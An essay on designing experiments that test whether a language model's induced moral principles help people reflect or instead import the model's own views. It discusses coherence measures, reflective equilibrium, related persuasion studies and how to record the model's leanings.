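# Testing whether AI feedback on a person's moral judgments aids reflection or imports the model's views

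## The feedback loop and the rival explanations of its effects

A language model can take a person's judgments on a set of moral cases and write general principles that would account for them. The person can accept or correct the principles, then return to the cases. Researchers have begun to build systems like this, some to teach AI what an individual user values and some to help people understand their own views. Someone who uses such a system may end up with more coherent opinions. This could be because the model helped them see what they already believed, or because they absorbed some of the model's opinions and took them for their own. The most obvious experiment, comparing people before and after they use the system, can't distinguish between these explanations, but other experiments can.

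Feedback on a person's moral judgments doesn't require a language model. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes reasoning tools, has a tool in which people rate moral scenarios and a simple statistical model estimates how much weight each person gives to fifteen moral dimensions. For most people, about eight of the fifteen are enough to predict their views. The tool profiles everyone on the same fifteen dimensions, whereas a language model can write new principles for each person in any terms. This makes the result more personal but also leaves much more room for the model's own leanings.

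### One turn of the loop

Call a person's verdict on one described situation a case judgment, and let it be a rating from 0 (clearly wrong) to 100 (clearly permissible). Suppose Ana rates four lies:

- A man tells his dying grandmother that the family still owns the farm, which it sold last year: 85.
- A woman tells a friend that she enjoyed his novel, which bored her: 75.
- A doctor tells a patient that her scan was clear, so that she can enjoy a holiday before she hears about the tumour: 15.
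- A manager who knows that layoffs are coming tells his staff that their jobs are safe, so that they can enjoy Christmas: 60.

A language model, acting as the extracting model, reads the cases and ratings and writes an induced principle, which is a general moral statement meant to account for the ratings. Suppose it writes, "A lie is permissible if it spares someone pain and does not take away a decision they would want to make." Ana could edit or reject this principle, but she endorses it. When she rates the cases again, she notices that the manager's staff might have started looking for other work, and she lowers her rating of that case from 60 to 25. Her ratings now agree with one another and with a principle she accepts. One pass through the feedback loop consists of judging cases, seeing induced principles, responding to them, and judging again.

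Ana's revision may be decent moral thinking, but it came partly from her own ratings and partly from the model's choice among the principles those ratings allowed. The model could instead have written "A lie is permissible unless it endangers the listener's health." This principle fits all four of her original ratings, including the one for the manager, so it fits them better than the principle she saw. If she had seen it, she would have had no reason to change her rating of 60. If the model tends to choose principles about autonomy, that tendency has now influenced Ana's view of the manager.

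*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) describes having language models write lists of principles to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. Different methods of discovering the principles produced lists that differed substantially in content but predicted the choices about equally well. Even with the wording fixed, when two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, against about 81% for a model compared with itself. Moral cases may behave differently from preferences about chatbot answers, but it is hard to see why a couple of dozen moral ratings would determine a principle more precisely.

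### Why coherence is worth seeking

Coherence here means how well a person's judgments fit one another and the principles the person accepts. The main philosophical reason for wanting it goes back to Nelson Goodman, who asked in the 1950s what could justify a rule of logic. According to his critic Stephen Stich, Goodman's answer was a process that brings judgments about particular inferences into accord with general principles of inference. John Rawls carried the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) under the name reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a mutual adjustment in which a person revises principles and judgments, in the light of argument and theory, until they agree. The person may give up a principle that conflicts with a firm judgment, or a judgment that conflicts with an attractive principle, as happened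 with Ana's 60.

Philosophers dispute whether this kind of agreement justifies the beliefs. A second encyclopedia article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes a reading on which the method is the best people can do but leaves open whether the resulting beliefs are justified. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) reviews an older complaint from Richard Hare and Richard Brandt that the procedure may only make a person's initial prejudices more consistent. Defenders reply that the "wide" form of the method also uses background theories, from psychology or economics for example, which have independent support and can expose a bad intuition. The feedback loop includes no such theories unless the participant supplies them. Greater coherence therefore doesn't prove that Ana's morals have improved, and an experiment on the loop should not claim to test whether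 they have.

Brophy also reports the objection that one starting point can lead to several equilibria, which matters more here. Ana's ratings could settle into a system built around people's decisions or one built around their health, so whoever proposes the first principle strongly influences which one she reaches. In Rawls's ideal, a person considers every principle to which they might plausibly conform their judgments, but a model that offers only a handful has already left out most of them.

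### A hypothetical study, and the published ones nearest to it

Suppose 200 participants each rate 40 short moral cases from 0 to 100. The extracting model sees 20 of the cases, with that participant's ratings, and writes five induced principles. It never sees the other 20, the held-out cases, so they can test whether the principles capture anything general about the person. Each participant endorses, edits or rejects each principle and then rates all 40 cases again. The researchers score each participant's coherence before and after, although how to compute such a score is a problem in its own right. Say the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 60 to 68.

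No one appears to have published this experiment. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search, on 4 December 2026, found no study that takes people through the whole loop with induced moral principles. The searches did not cover PubMed, the medical research database, so they could have missed a study there.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is the closest match. In this study, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in each of 20 pairs drawn from everyday moral dilemmas. After each choice, about two thirds of the participants saw three plain-language inferences about their preferences. Some could affirm or remove each inference, while others could change its strength. The aim was to predict people's choices better. Compared with a model that used the choices alone, affirming and removing inferences raised accuracy on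 choices left out of the fitting by 4.5 percentage points, and changing their strength raised it by 2.3. There was no second round of judgments, so the experiment cannot show whether reading the inferences changed anyone's mind.

Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which reports two studies with 30 participants in total, bears more directly on the worry about influence. In the larger study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features lay behind each person's verdicts and suggested others to consider, and the person replied. From the interviews, Blair and colleagues concluded that the model's suggestions "actively shaped" participants' definitions of respect. Some people refined their definitions and some took up new considerations, while at least one kept their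 original view. Blair and colleagues count this in favour of reflective dialogue, but someone worried that people absorb the model's views could cite the same results. Participants labelled their 50 test scenarios only after the dialogue, and no comparison group saw suggestions unrelated to its own verdicts, so the data cannot show whether the suggestions aided reflection or imported the model's views.

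*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) leaves much the same ambiguity. Twenty people chatted with a bot for about a month and then inspected a portrait of their values that a model had inferred from the chats. Five of them preferred the model's chart to the one based on their own questionnaire answers. A related paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), describes the AI as having reshaped participants' self-perception. Those five may have learned something about themselves or deferred to a model that sounded confident. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no control group and no repeated moral judgments. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) proposed joint reflection between people and AI, explicitly modelled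 on reflective equilibrium, but they illustrated it with a worked example about fair negotiation and ran no experiment.

### What could produce the eight points

The hopeful explanation for the imaginary rise from 60 to 68 is reflective aid, a gain in coherence that comes from the person's own commitments and reasoning. On this explanation, Ana already cared about people's decisions, the principle put this into words, and she saw that her rating of the manager was inconsistent with it.

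Import is a change that comes from the model's leanings rather than the person's own judgments, though to the person it may feel exactly like insight. On this explanation, Ana had no settled view about decisions, and she adjusted her judgments because a principle that reflected the model's leaning toward autonomy sounded wise. The worry has some basis, since researchers have reported that people's judgments shift in experiments with chatbots instructed to argue a moral position.

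The principles might also be so generic that almost anybody would accept them. "It is wrong to cause needless suffering" is consistent with nearly any set of ratings. If the coherence score counts agreement between ratings and accepted principles, endorsing five such principles raises it even if no rating changes. Psychologists call the readiness to see oneself in vague descriptions the Barnum effect. People's approval of a description is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In a parallel experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues on choosing films, the affirm-or-remove feedback did not improve predictive accuracy (a change of −0.7 points, well within noise), yet participants still clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback.

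Extra time to think could also explain why people change their judgments. Anyone who reads 40 cases twice can reconsider them, and some people would have caught the manager's lie on a second reading without being shown a principle. That is real reflection, but the model's feedback didn't cause it.

Participants also tend to guess what a study is for and act accordingly, which psychologists call experimenter demand. A person who has just endorsed a principle and then rates the same cases again can easily guess that the researchers hope the new ratings will match it. That person may change their ratings out of politeness, or to avoid looking inconsistent, without changing their convictions.

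Last, the rise could be chance. People do not give identical ratings on two occasions even when nothing has happened in between, and in a small sample the wobbles can add up to an apparent gain. A more systematic form of this is regression to the mean: extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones, because part of what made them extreme was luck. Let $m$ be the average rating of a case across participants, $x$ one participant's first rating, and $r$ the test-retest reliability, meaning the correlation between answers to the same cases on two occasions with no intervention between them. If the average and the spread stay the same, and the relation between the two sets of answers is roughly linear, the expected second rating is

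$$m + r(x - m).$$

With $m = 50$, $r = 0.7$ and a first rating of 90, the expected second rating is 78, a drop of 12 points even if no one influences the person.

Regression to the mean distorts results most when researchers select on the first measurement. If they recruit only people with low coherence, or look only at ratings that clashed with a principle, some of the inconsistency is noise and will shrink without any intervention. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which this effect can closely resemble persuasion. The researchers instructed a chatbot to lower a participant's rating of how immoral an act was if it was above the scale's midpoint, and to raise it if it was below. If average ratings were near the midpoint, regression would move ratings in the same direction. The 53 participants also talked to a neutral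 chatbot about non-moral subjects, and this kind of comparison is needed to distinguish persuasion from changes that would have happened anyway.

### Why one group is not enough

As a simplification, suppose that the contributions just add up. Write $A$ for reflective aid, $I$ for import, $G$ for generic principles, $T$ for extra time, $D$ for demand and the wish to look consistent, and $\varepsilon$ for chance, including regression. A before-and-after comparison in a single group measures

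$$\Delta = A + I + G + T + D + \varepsilon = 8.$$

This is one equation with six unknowns, so aid could account for all eight points or none of them. A bigger sample would not help much, because it shrinks only the random part of $\varepsilon$, and a tiny p-value would show only that luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Asking participants whether they found the principles helpful would not help much either, since people would probably say yes under most of these explanations.

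A second group that gets some of the ingredients but not others does help. Each such condition is called an arm of the experiment, and random assignment means that chance decides who goes into which arm. People who are unusually thoughtful, eager to please, or different in ways nobody thought to measure then end up in every arm in about equal numbers. Chance can still leave the arms unequal, so researchers often measure participants beforehand to check. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), for example, 124 people first answered a set of moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot programmed to stress either duties or consequences, and they checked whether the two arms had started out with similar moral inclinations.

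Suppose researchers add an arm to the hypothetical study in which people spend the same number of minutes rethinking the cases with no model output, and their coherence rises by 5 points. Both arms include $T$ and, on average, the same $\varepsilon$, so subtracting this gain from the full loop's gain removes both. The remaining 3 points consist of $A$, $I$, $G$ and whatever part of $D$ comes from having principles to live up to. To separate these components, researchers need arms that match the full loop more closely and each differ from it in a single ingredient.

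Three points on an invented scale mean little by themselves, so researchers usually report an effect size. The commonest is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals within an arm differ:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

If individual gains have a standard deviation of 12, the 3-point difference gives $d = 0.25$. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers who compare two measurements on the same people can use a related figure, $d_z$, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a 4.5-point improvement, with a $d_z$ of 0.39. This figure is not interchangeable with $d$, because $d_z$ is often larger for the same raw change, as stable differences between people drop out of the denominator.

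Aid and import can occur together. Ana may have cared a little about people's decisions before she started, and the model's phrasing may have made her care more, in which case her drop from 60 to 25 reflects both. The mixture probably varies between people and between extracting models. Ending up nearer to the model's opinion doesn't show how much of each occurred, since Ana's own commitments might lead there anyway, and a person can adopt a model's opinion without becoming more coherent. The experiment therefore has to estimate the amount of aid and the amount of import, each with a margin of error. A finding that 2 of the 3 remaining points are aid and half a point is import would be much more useful than a finding that the model "helps".

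## Measuring whether a person's judgments have become more coherent

The coherence score that rose from 60 to 68 in the hypothetical study doesn't exist yet. Researchers would have to choose how to compute it, and different methods can give different results for the same person. Some methods compare a person's verdicts with the principles that person accepts, while others only compare the verdicts with one another. Under any of these methods, the score can rise without the person's thinking improving, so researchers need to know what can raise it.

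### Predicting held-out verdicts

If Ana's principle about pain and decisions captures something general about her, a stranger who knows the principle but not her ratings should be able to guess how she rates a lie that the extracting model never saw. Let $y_i$ be her verdict on held-out case $i$, reduced to "wrong" (a rating below 50) or "permissible", and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the verdict that her accepted principles imply. Over $n$ held-out cases, the fit is the share of matches:

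$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The test needs held-out cases because a model can always find principles that fit the ratings it has already seen. For example, "Only doctors may not lie" fits all four of Ana's original ratings, but we probably learn very little about her from it.

Raw fit also needs a correction for the base rate, meaning the share of cases that get the person's commonest verdict. Suppose a participant calls 14 of 20 held-out cases wrong. Someone who guessed "wrong" every time would score 70%. Principles that predict 16 of the 20 verdicts score 80%, which sounds good, but they add only ten points, or two cases. With $b$ for the base rate, a corrected score is

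$$H^* = \frac{H - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.80 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.33.$$

So the principles close a third of the gap between blind guessing and perfect prediction. The correction matters even more when researchers measure change. Suppose that after the loop the same participant calls 18 of the 20 cases wrong, and the principles now imply "wrong" for all 20. Raw fit rises from 80% to 90% because the participant now condemns nearly everything, but $H^*$ falls from 0.33 to zero.

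Researchers can also usefully check which verdicts the principles predict correctly. Sixteen correct predictions could mean 13 of the 14 "wrong" verdicts and 3 of the 6 "permissible" ones, or 11 of the 14 and 5 of the 6. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is 71% in the first case and 81% in the second, while guessing the same verdict every time always gets 50%. Researchers could instead keep the full 0 to 100 ratings and measure the squared error of the predictions, but most principles don't imply a number. Ana's principle, for example, doesn't specify whether a permissible lie should get 65 or 95.

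With 20 cases, one person's score is very rough. If the true fit is 80%, the standard error is about nine points, so a ten-point gain for a single participant is almost no evidence of greater coherence. Averaging over 200 participants reduces this source of error to about 0.6 points.

The "before" score has a further problem, which is that Ana hadn't accepted any principles before the loop, so there is nothing to compare her ratings with at that stage. One solution is to measure how well the principles she ends up accepting fit her original ratings of the held-out cases, and then how well they fit her new ones. She gave the original ratings before she saw any principle, so no principle can have influenced them, and a good fit to them is evidence that the principles describe her. A better fit to the new ratings shows only that she has moved toward the principles, which both reflective aid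 and import would produce. If one participant's $H^*$ goes from 0.33 to 0.50 and another's goes from 0.05 to 0.50, both end with the same fit, but the second accepted principles that barely fit their earlier verdicts.

### Who decides what a principle implies

All of this assumes that someone can say what a principle implies about a case. Ana, a stranger and a language model could disagree about whether the manager who hides the layoffs takes away a decision his staff would want to make.

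Although Ana knows best what she meant by her principles, the fit will probably be too high if she applies them to her own cases. She remembers roughly how she rated the manager, and she can read "a decision they would want to make" broadly or narrowly until the principle matches her rating.

Blinded raters can predict a person's verdicts from her principles without seeing her ratings or her arm of the experiment, so neither can influence their predictions. But raters also have moral opinions of their own. A rater given the principle "It is wrong to cause needless suffering" and a story about a man who kicks a dog for fun will predict "wrong" and almost certainly be right, but would have been right without the principle. Researchers can correct for this by asking other raters to predict the same verdicts without the principles, and counting only the improvement over their accuracy. This baseline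 is often harder to beat than the base rate.

Raters should also be free to answer that the principles don't settle a case. Suppose a participant's principles settle 10 of the 20 cases, and the rater predicts 9 of those correctly. For the other 10, the researchers fill in the participant's most common verdict, which is right 7 times. The total is again 16 of 20, but readers can now see that the principles settled only half the cases. The main drawback is the labour, since having two raters judge 20 cases for each of 200 participants takes 8,000 predictions, not counting the baseline.

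A second language model could make those predictions cheaply. However, it probably learned from much the same text as the extracting model, and may fall back on the same moral leanings where a principle is unclear. If participants have moved toward those leanings, the second model will predict their judgments better, and the researchers will mistake imported views for coherence. The second model also applies principles noisily, as Clifford and colleagues found with chatbot answers. Its errors will bias a comparison between arms if they become rarer as people move toward the model's views, but will have little effect if they are equally common in every arm. It would therefore be sensible to check a sample of the model's predictions against human raters separately in each arm.

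The danger is greater if a model scores coherence directly, with no principles in between. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the logarithm of their joint probability under a learning system such as a language model:

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The answers are coherent if a pretrained model assigns each one a high probability given the ones before it. Qiu and colleagues study how language models can improve their own accuracy without outside supervision, and they prove that a pretrained model's probabilities have advantages as a measure for that purpose. Applied to people's moral ratings, the same formula would favour opinions to which the model already assigns a high probability. Someone who replaced unusual but consistent moral views with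 conventional ones would appear to become more coherent.

### Treating like cases alike

Some tests avoid the whole problem of interpreting principles. If two cases differ only in something morally irrelevant, such as wording, a coherent person should judge them the same way. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,313 people built on this idea. Participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and the inconsistency score added up the gaps:

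$$IS = \sum_{k=1}^{5} |a_k - b_k|$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the answers to the two cases in pair $k$, so the score runs from 0 to 25. In the first round, people answered the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs, and the average score was 5.16. They then judged the cases again, with no model involved. When the cases appeared on separate screens, inconsistency fell by 23% on average. It fell by 38% when each pair appeared together on one screen, and by 48% when people also saw their first answers and had to say whether these were consistent. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant ($p = 0.069$).

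Of the pairs that were inconsistent at first, 63% became less so, but some of these gaps would have shrunk by chance alone because the pairs were selected for having a gap at the start. The average score avoids this problem because it covers all the pairs, including those that started out consistent. The results also suggest that the way researchers display the cases affects how much coherence they find. If a feedback loop happened to put related cases next to each other, the layout alone could raise the score, whatever the principles contained.

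The obvious way to cheat on this measure is to give every case the same answer. Someone who chooses 3 throughout gets a perfect score of 0. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the gaps within pairs with the gaps between unrelated cases:

$$K = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (a_k - b_k)^2}{\text{mean of } (a_k - b_l)^2 \text{ for } k \neq l}$$

Someone who treats equivalent cases alike and different cases differently scores near 1, and someone who answers at random scores around 0. If someone always answers 3, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the score is undefined and the researchers can see they've learned nothing about this person's coherence.

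Much of the older evidence on framing effects (changes in judgment caused by irrelevant differences in presentation) can't supply scores of this kind. Researchers usually gave each wording to a different group and compared the averages. If a change of wording raised ratings by 20 points for half of people and lowered them by 20 for the other half, the averages would be identical even though everyone was inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that such designs alone can't accurately measure the size of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

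Participants who judge both versions of a case may notice the pairing. Putting filler cases between the two versions helps, and so does a gap of several days, although people's answers normally vary somewhat between sessions. Researchers also have to decide which differences between the versions are morally irrelevant. A participant who thinks it matters whether a person causes a death by pushing or by pulling a lever may have a principle, and a researcher who scores that pair as inconsistent is judging the participant's ethics rather than their coherence.

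It would be best to run the test on new pairs after the loop, because a person who treats both cases in a new pair alike has learned something more general than how to fix old answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects, and their earlier work found that professional philosophers were no less prone to order effects than other people. This is compatible with the improvement in *Fallible but improvable*, since people can fix an inconsistency when they revisit it and still be inconsistent on the next pair.

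Researchers have to use the same moral word in both rounds of questions. *It's not right but it's permitted* discusses a 2010 study by O'Hara and colleagues in which switching between moral terms had a small but significant effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in judgments. The study showed every participant all the terms, which may have given away its purpose. Still, if researchers ask whether an act is "permissible" in the first round and "wrong" in the second, they can't attribute a small shift to the principles.

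### Transitive choices and stable rankings

Ratings on a single scale can't reveal cycles in a person's moral judgments, because the ratings automatically put the cases in order. Comparisons can. If Ana compares three lies two at a time, she might say that the doctor's lie is worse than the manager's, the manager's is worse than the one about the novel, and the one about the novel is worse than the doctor's. This cycle violates transitivity, one of the axioms economists expect of consistent choices.

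With $m$ acts and a choice between every possible pair, the statistician Maurice Kendall's coefficient of consistence compares the number of cyclic triples, $c$, with the largest number possible. For an odd number of acts it is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{24c}{m^3 - m}.$$

Comparing seven acts in pairs takes 21 choices and allows at most 14 cycles, so a person with 3 cycles scores about 0.79. Someone who flips a coin for each choice would average 0.375, which is a more realistic floor than zero. A person can also score high easily by following a crude rule. The rule "the act that harms more people is worse" produces no cycles as long as each act harms a different number of people, and a person who borrowed the rule from the model scores as well as one who has always believed it.

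A person's judgments should also rank the same acts in the same order however researchers ask about them, a requirement called procedure invariance. To measure this, researchers can rank the acts once from the person's ratings and once from their choices, then compute Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of acts in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

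People often fail this test. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, of dilemmas about killing one person to save others. In some dilemmas the killing was direct and saved many people, while in others it was indirect, through some intervening mechanism, and saved a few. People who saw only one kind rated the direct killings as worse, but people who saw both kinds side by side judged the indirect ones worse. Participants also favoured the direct killings more often in a matching task, where they filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right, than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

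*Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), a poster from the same project, reports the sizes of these effects. When participants evaluated the killings separately, direct ones averaged 0.13 and indirect ones 1.32, with higher numbers meaning more right. Side by side, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The reversal is therefore mostly the disappearance of a large difference, leaving the two nearly tied. The matching effect looks much more robust. In a study of 134 undergraduates who attended two sessions about two weeks apart, matching answers favoured direct killing in 86% of pairs, compared with 54% for choices and 52% for ratings.

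Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment, according to the task. If so, a rise in coherence under one question format might not carry over to another, and researchers who want to claim a broader rise need to test at least two formats. Pairing matching with choosing would make the test harder, because people's answers differ between those two formats. However, a person can still pass by counting lives and ignoring everything else, and the matching format tends to encourage this.

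### A formula for reflective equilibrium

The formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) takes account of how far a person's judgments have moved from their initial ones, which none of the scores so far does. The model represents a topic as a fixed list of $N$ sentences and their negations, with known logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a set of principles together with everything the principles entail. The model scores the commitments and theory together on three criteria.

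Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail costs 1, and each implication of the theory on which the person has no view costs 0.3. Faithfulness compares the current commitments with the initial ones, at a cost of 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed. If $D$ is the total cost, both scores have the form

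$$1 - \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^2.$$

Systematicity rises when few principles entail many sentences. With $p$ principles that entail $q$ sentences, including themselves, it equals $1 - ((p-1)/q)^2$. The overall score is a weighted sum. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

$$Z = 0.35 \times \text{account} + 0.55 \times \text{systematicity} + 0.10 \times \text{faithfulness}.$$

Without the faithfulness measure, a person could get a perfect score simply by adopting someone else's simple theory. Suppose a person starts with a view on each of ten sentences, then accepts a one-principle theory that settles all ten and contradicts six of those views. If the person now believes everything the theory entails, account and systematicity are both 1, and only faithfulness drops, to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$.

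With the weights above, this convert still scores 0.964. Another person might keep all ten views and find four principles that entail seven of them and contradict the other three. That person scores 0.91 on both account and systematicity and 1 on faithfulness, but only 0.919 in total. Even a convert who reversed all ten original views would get 0.90. Beisbart and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate how the model works, and they treat the right weights as an open question. But researchers who used the total as an outcome measure would be rewarding conversion. They should report the three parts separately, and probably the number of abandoned views as well, because squaring penalizes the first few reversals very little. Two reversals out of ten lower faithfulness by only 0.04.

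Faithfulness has two other limits. The model doesn't penalise new commitments, because its creators see no harm in expanding one's views. If Ana had no opinion about the value of decisions and adopted one from the extracting model, her faithfulness would stay at 1. Low faithfulness also isn't always bad. In one simulation, the agent starts with commitments that contradict each other and drops the one that fits worst with the rest, which is what reflection is supposed to achieve.

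Another simulation is more troubling for the feedback loop. The agent begins with five consistent views, some of which follow from one principle and some from a rival. Two end states are equally good, and the agent gives up a different pair of views in each. The program breaks the tie at random. In the feedback loop, the extracting model would break it by choosing which principle to show, and every part of the score would be the same either way.

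Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since examined models of this type numerically in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. To use one on real participants, someone would have to turn ratings into accepted or rejected sentences and decide what each principle entails. Researchers would again have to choose whether the participant, blinded raters or a second model does this.

### Cognitive feedback and the lens model

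Psychologists were showing people summaries of their own judgments long before language models existed. Kenneth Hammond, building on Egon Brunswik's work on perception, studied how people combine several cues into one judgment, as a doctor does when estimating the severity of an illness from test results. In his lens model, researchers fit a linear equation to a person's judgments:

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + \dots + b_k x_{ik}$$

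Each $x$ is a cue and each $b$ is the weight that the person seems to give it. The consistency index, $R_s$, is the correlation between the person's actual judgments and the equation's predictions. It is 1 if the person applies the same weights every time and lower if they apply them erratically.

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can fit a second equation to the correct answers. Let $R_e$ be how well the cues predict the truth and $G$ the correlation between the two equations' predictions. If whatever the equations leave out is unrelated, the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth is

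$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s.$$

A doctor with $G = 0.95$, $R_e = 0.9$ and $R_s = 0.7$ makes judgments that correlate 0.60 with the correct answers. Raising only $R_s$, the consistency of the judgments, to 0.9 would increase that correlation to 0.77. In ethics there is no agreed list of correct answers, so only $R_s$ can be measured, and a rise in it can't show that the judgments have improved.

Cognitive feedback means telling people about these relationships, often including the weights inferred from their own judgments. *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* (Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, 1989) reviewed the experiments, separating information about the person's own weights from information about the task, meaning how the cues relate to the correct answer. Task information seemed to account for most of the improvement, and there was little evidence that people improved after seeing only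 their own weights. This is discouraging for the idea that showing people the patterns in their own judgments is enough to help them. It is also a reason to be suspicious of large effects in the feedback loop, because participants may take the model's principles as information about the right answers. The comparison is loose, since those experiments measured accuracy rather than coherence, and a principle in words may be easier to use than a list of weights.

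Researchers could compute $R_s$ for moral cases by coding each case for features such as the pain a lie spares, much as Clearer Thinking's tool does with its fifteen dimensions. They would need far more cases than features. With 15 features and 20 ratings, even random ratings would give an average $R_s^2$ of $15/19$, or about 0.79, so almost everybody would look consistent. Predicting held-out ratings avoids this problem. A linear equation also treats exceptions as noise, so a person who carefully applies "never lie, unless a life is at stake" could look erratic. Finally, $R_s$ doesn't depend on whose weights a person uses, so if Ana replaced all her weights with the model's, her consistency could stay the same or rise.

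### Coherence that appears without help

People's judgments can also become more coherent just because they have to make a decision. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon first had students rate arguments in isolation, such as whether an electronic bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. These ratings were only weakly related to one another. The students then read a legal case in which a software company sued an investor over a negative message he had posted on such a board. After reaching a verdict, they rated the arguments again, and their ratings had shifted to support the side they had chosen.

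The students' views grew more coherent even though nobody had shown them a principle or pointed out a conflict. This happened because they shifted their assessments of separate questions toward one conclusion, which is hardly careful reflection. Something similar could happen when a participant clicks "endorse", or even earlier, during the first round of ratings. Researchers should therefore measure coherence before participants make any overall commitment, and should expect some increase in every arm.

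### What inflates each measure

A person can raise their coherence score with little reflection by using principles so vague that whoever applies them fills in the answer, by giving the same answer to every case, or by adopting another person's or a model's theory wholesale. The measures differ in which of these raise the score.

| Measure | Vague principles | Same answer every time | Wholesale adoption |
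|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fit to new held-out ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, corrected for base rate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrected fit to original held-out ratings | Yes | No | No |
| Gaps within equivalent pairs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps compared with unrelated cases | No | No | Yes |
| Transitive choices | No | No, if the sides are shuffled | Yes |
| Same ranking in two formats | No | No | Yes |
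| Account and systematicity | Only if raters fill the gaps | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness | No | No, unless the person began that way | No |
| Consistency index $R_s$ | No | No | Yes |

Predictions from blinded raters who haven't seen the principles would remove most of the problem with vagueness. Adoption of the model's views is harder to handle, because a person who adopts a coherent set of views does become more coherent. Only two measures in the table resist this problem, and both rely on what the person thought before seeing any principles. Neither can detect an adopted view on a question where the person had no earlier view. An experiment therefore also needs a direct measure of model pull, which is how far the person's answers move toward the model's as a share of the initial distance between them.

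People are poor judges of whether their own views have become clearer or more consistent, so asking participants is unreliable, even though it would be much easier. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with samples representative of the UK population, one with 814 participants and the other with 1,623. In both, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own. Participants who don't see an inconsistency in their own judgments are unlikely to notice whether it has been resolved.

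People don't always fix an inconsistency they notice. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who openly recognised their inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some recognised it and left it alone, while others reduced it without acknowledging it. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measuring consistency. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants preferred some profiles to others that predicted their choices just as well. Researchers can still record how clear people feel as a separate outcome, because users would have good reason to want to know if a system made them feel much clearer while their answers to equivalent cases stayed as far apart as before.

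## Measuring whether the person has moved toward the model

Researchers can't tell whether a person has moved toward the model until they know the model's own answers. Ana lowered her rating of the manager's lie from 60 to 25 after she read a principle about decisions. She moved most of the way to the extracting model's opinion if it would rate the lie 20, but away from its opinion if it would rate the lie 70.

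### Recording the model's own answers

In many persuasion experiments, researchers know the model's position because they chose it. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), for example, an AI argued for a set position with 403 people, and GPT-5.5 scored each of their 1,209 turns from 0 to 100 for agreement. People's expressed views moved toward the AI's position on both political and non-political topics, but more slowly on political ones. Researchers don't assign a position to an extracting model, so they have to measure the leanings its training produced.

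The simplest way to measure the model's own views is to have it rate the same 40 cases, with the same scale and instructions that participants get. Each rating should come from a fresh conversation that contains no participant's answers, because a model that has seen them may adjust its ratings to match. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so researchers should collect perhaps 20 per case and average them. Any random error left in the average makes people seem further from the model than they are, which makes the measured pull toward the model too small.

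Repeating one question 20 times isn't enough, because the wording affects the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested language models on political questions in versions that differed only in politically loaded terms. The answers shifted toward the side associated with the terms, and some models reversed their stated position. Assumptions built into the question also moved the answers of all seven models in the main analysis. Researchers should therefore phrase each moral question in several ways and set aside the cases where the average depends heavily on the phrasing, because the model has no stable opinion on them for anyone to move toward.

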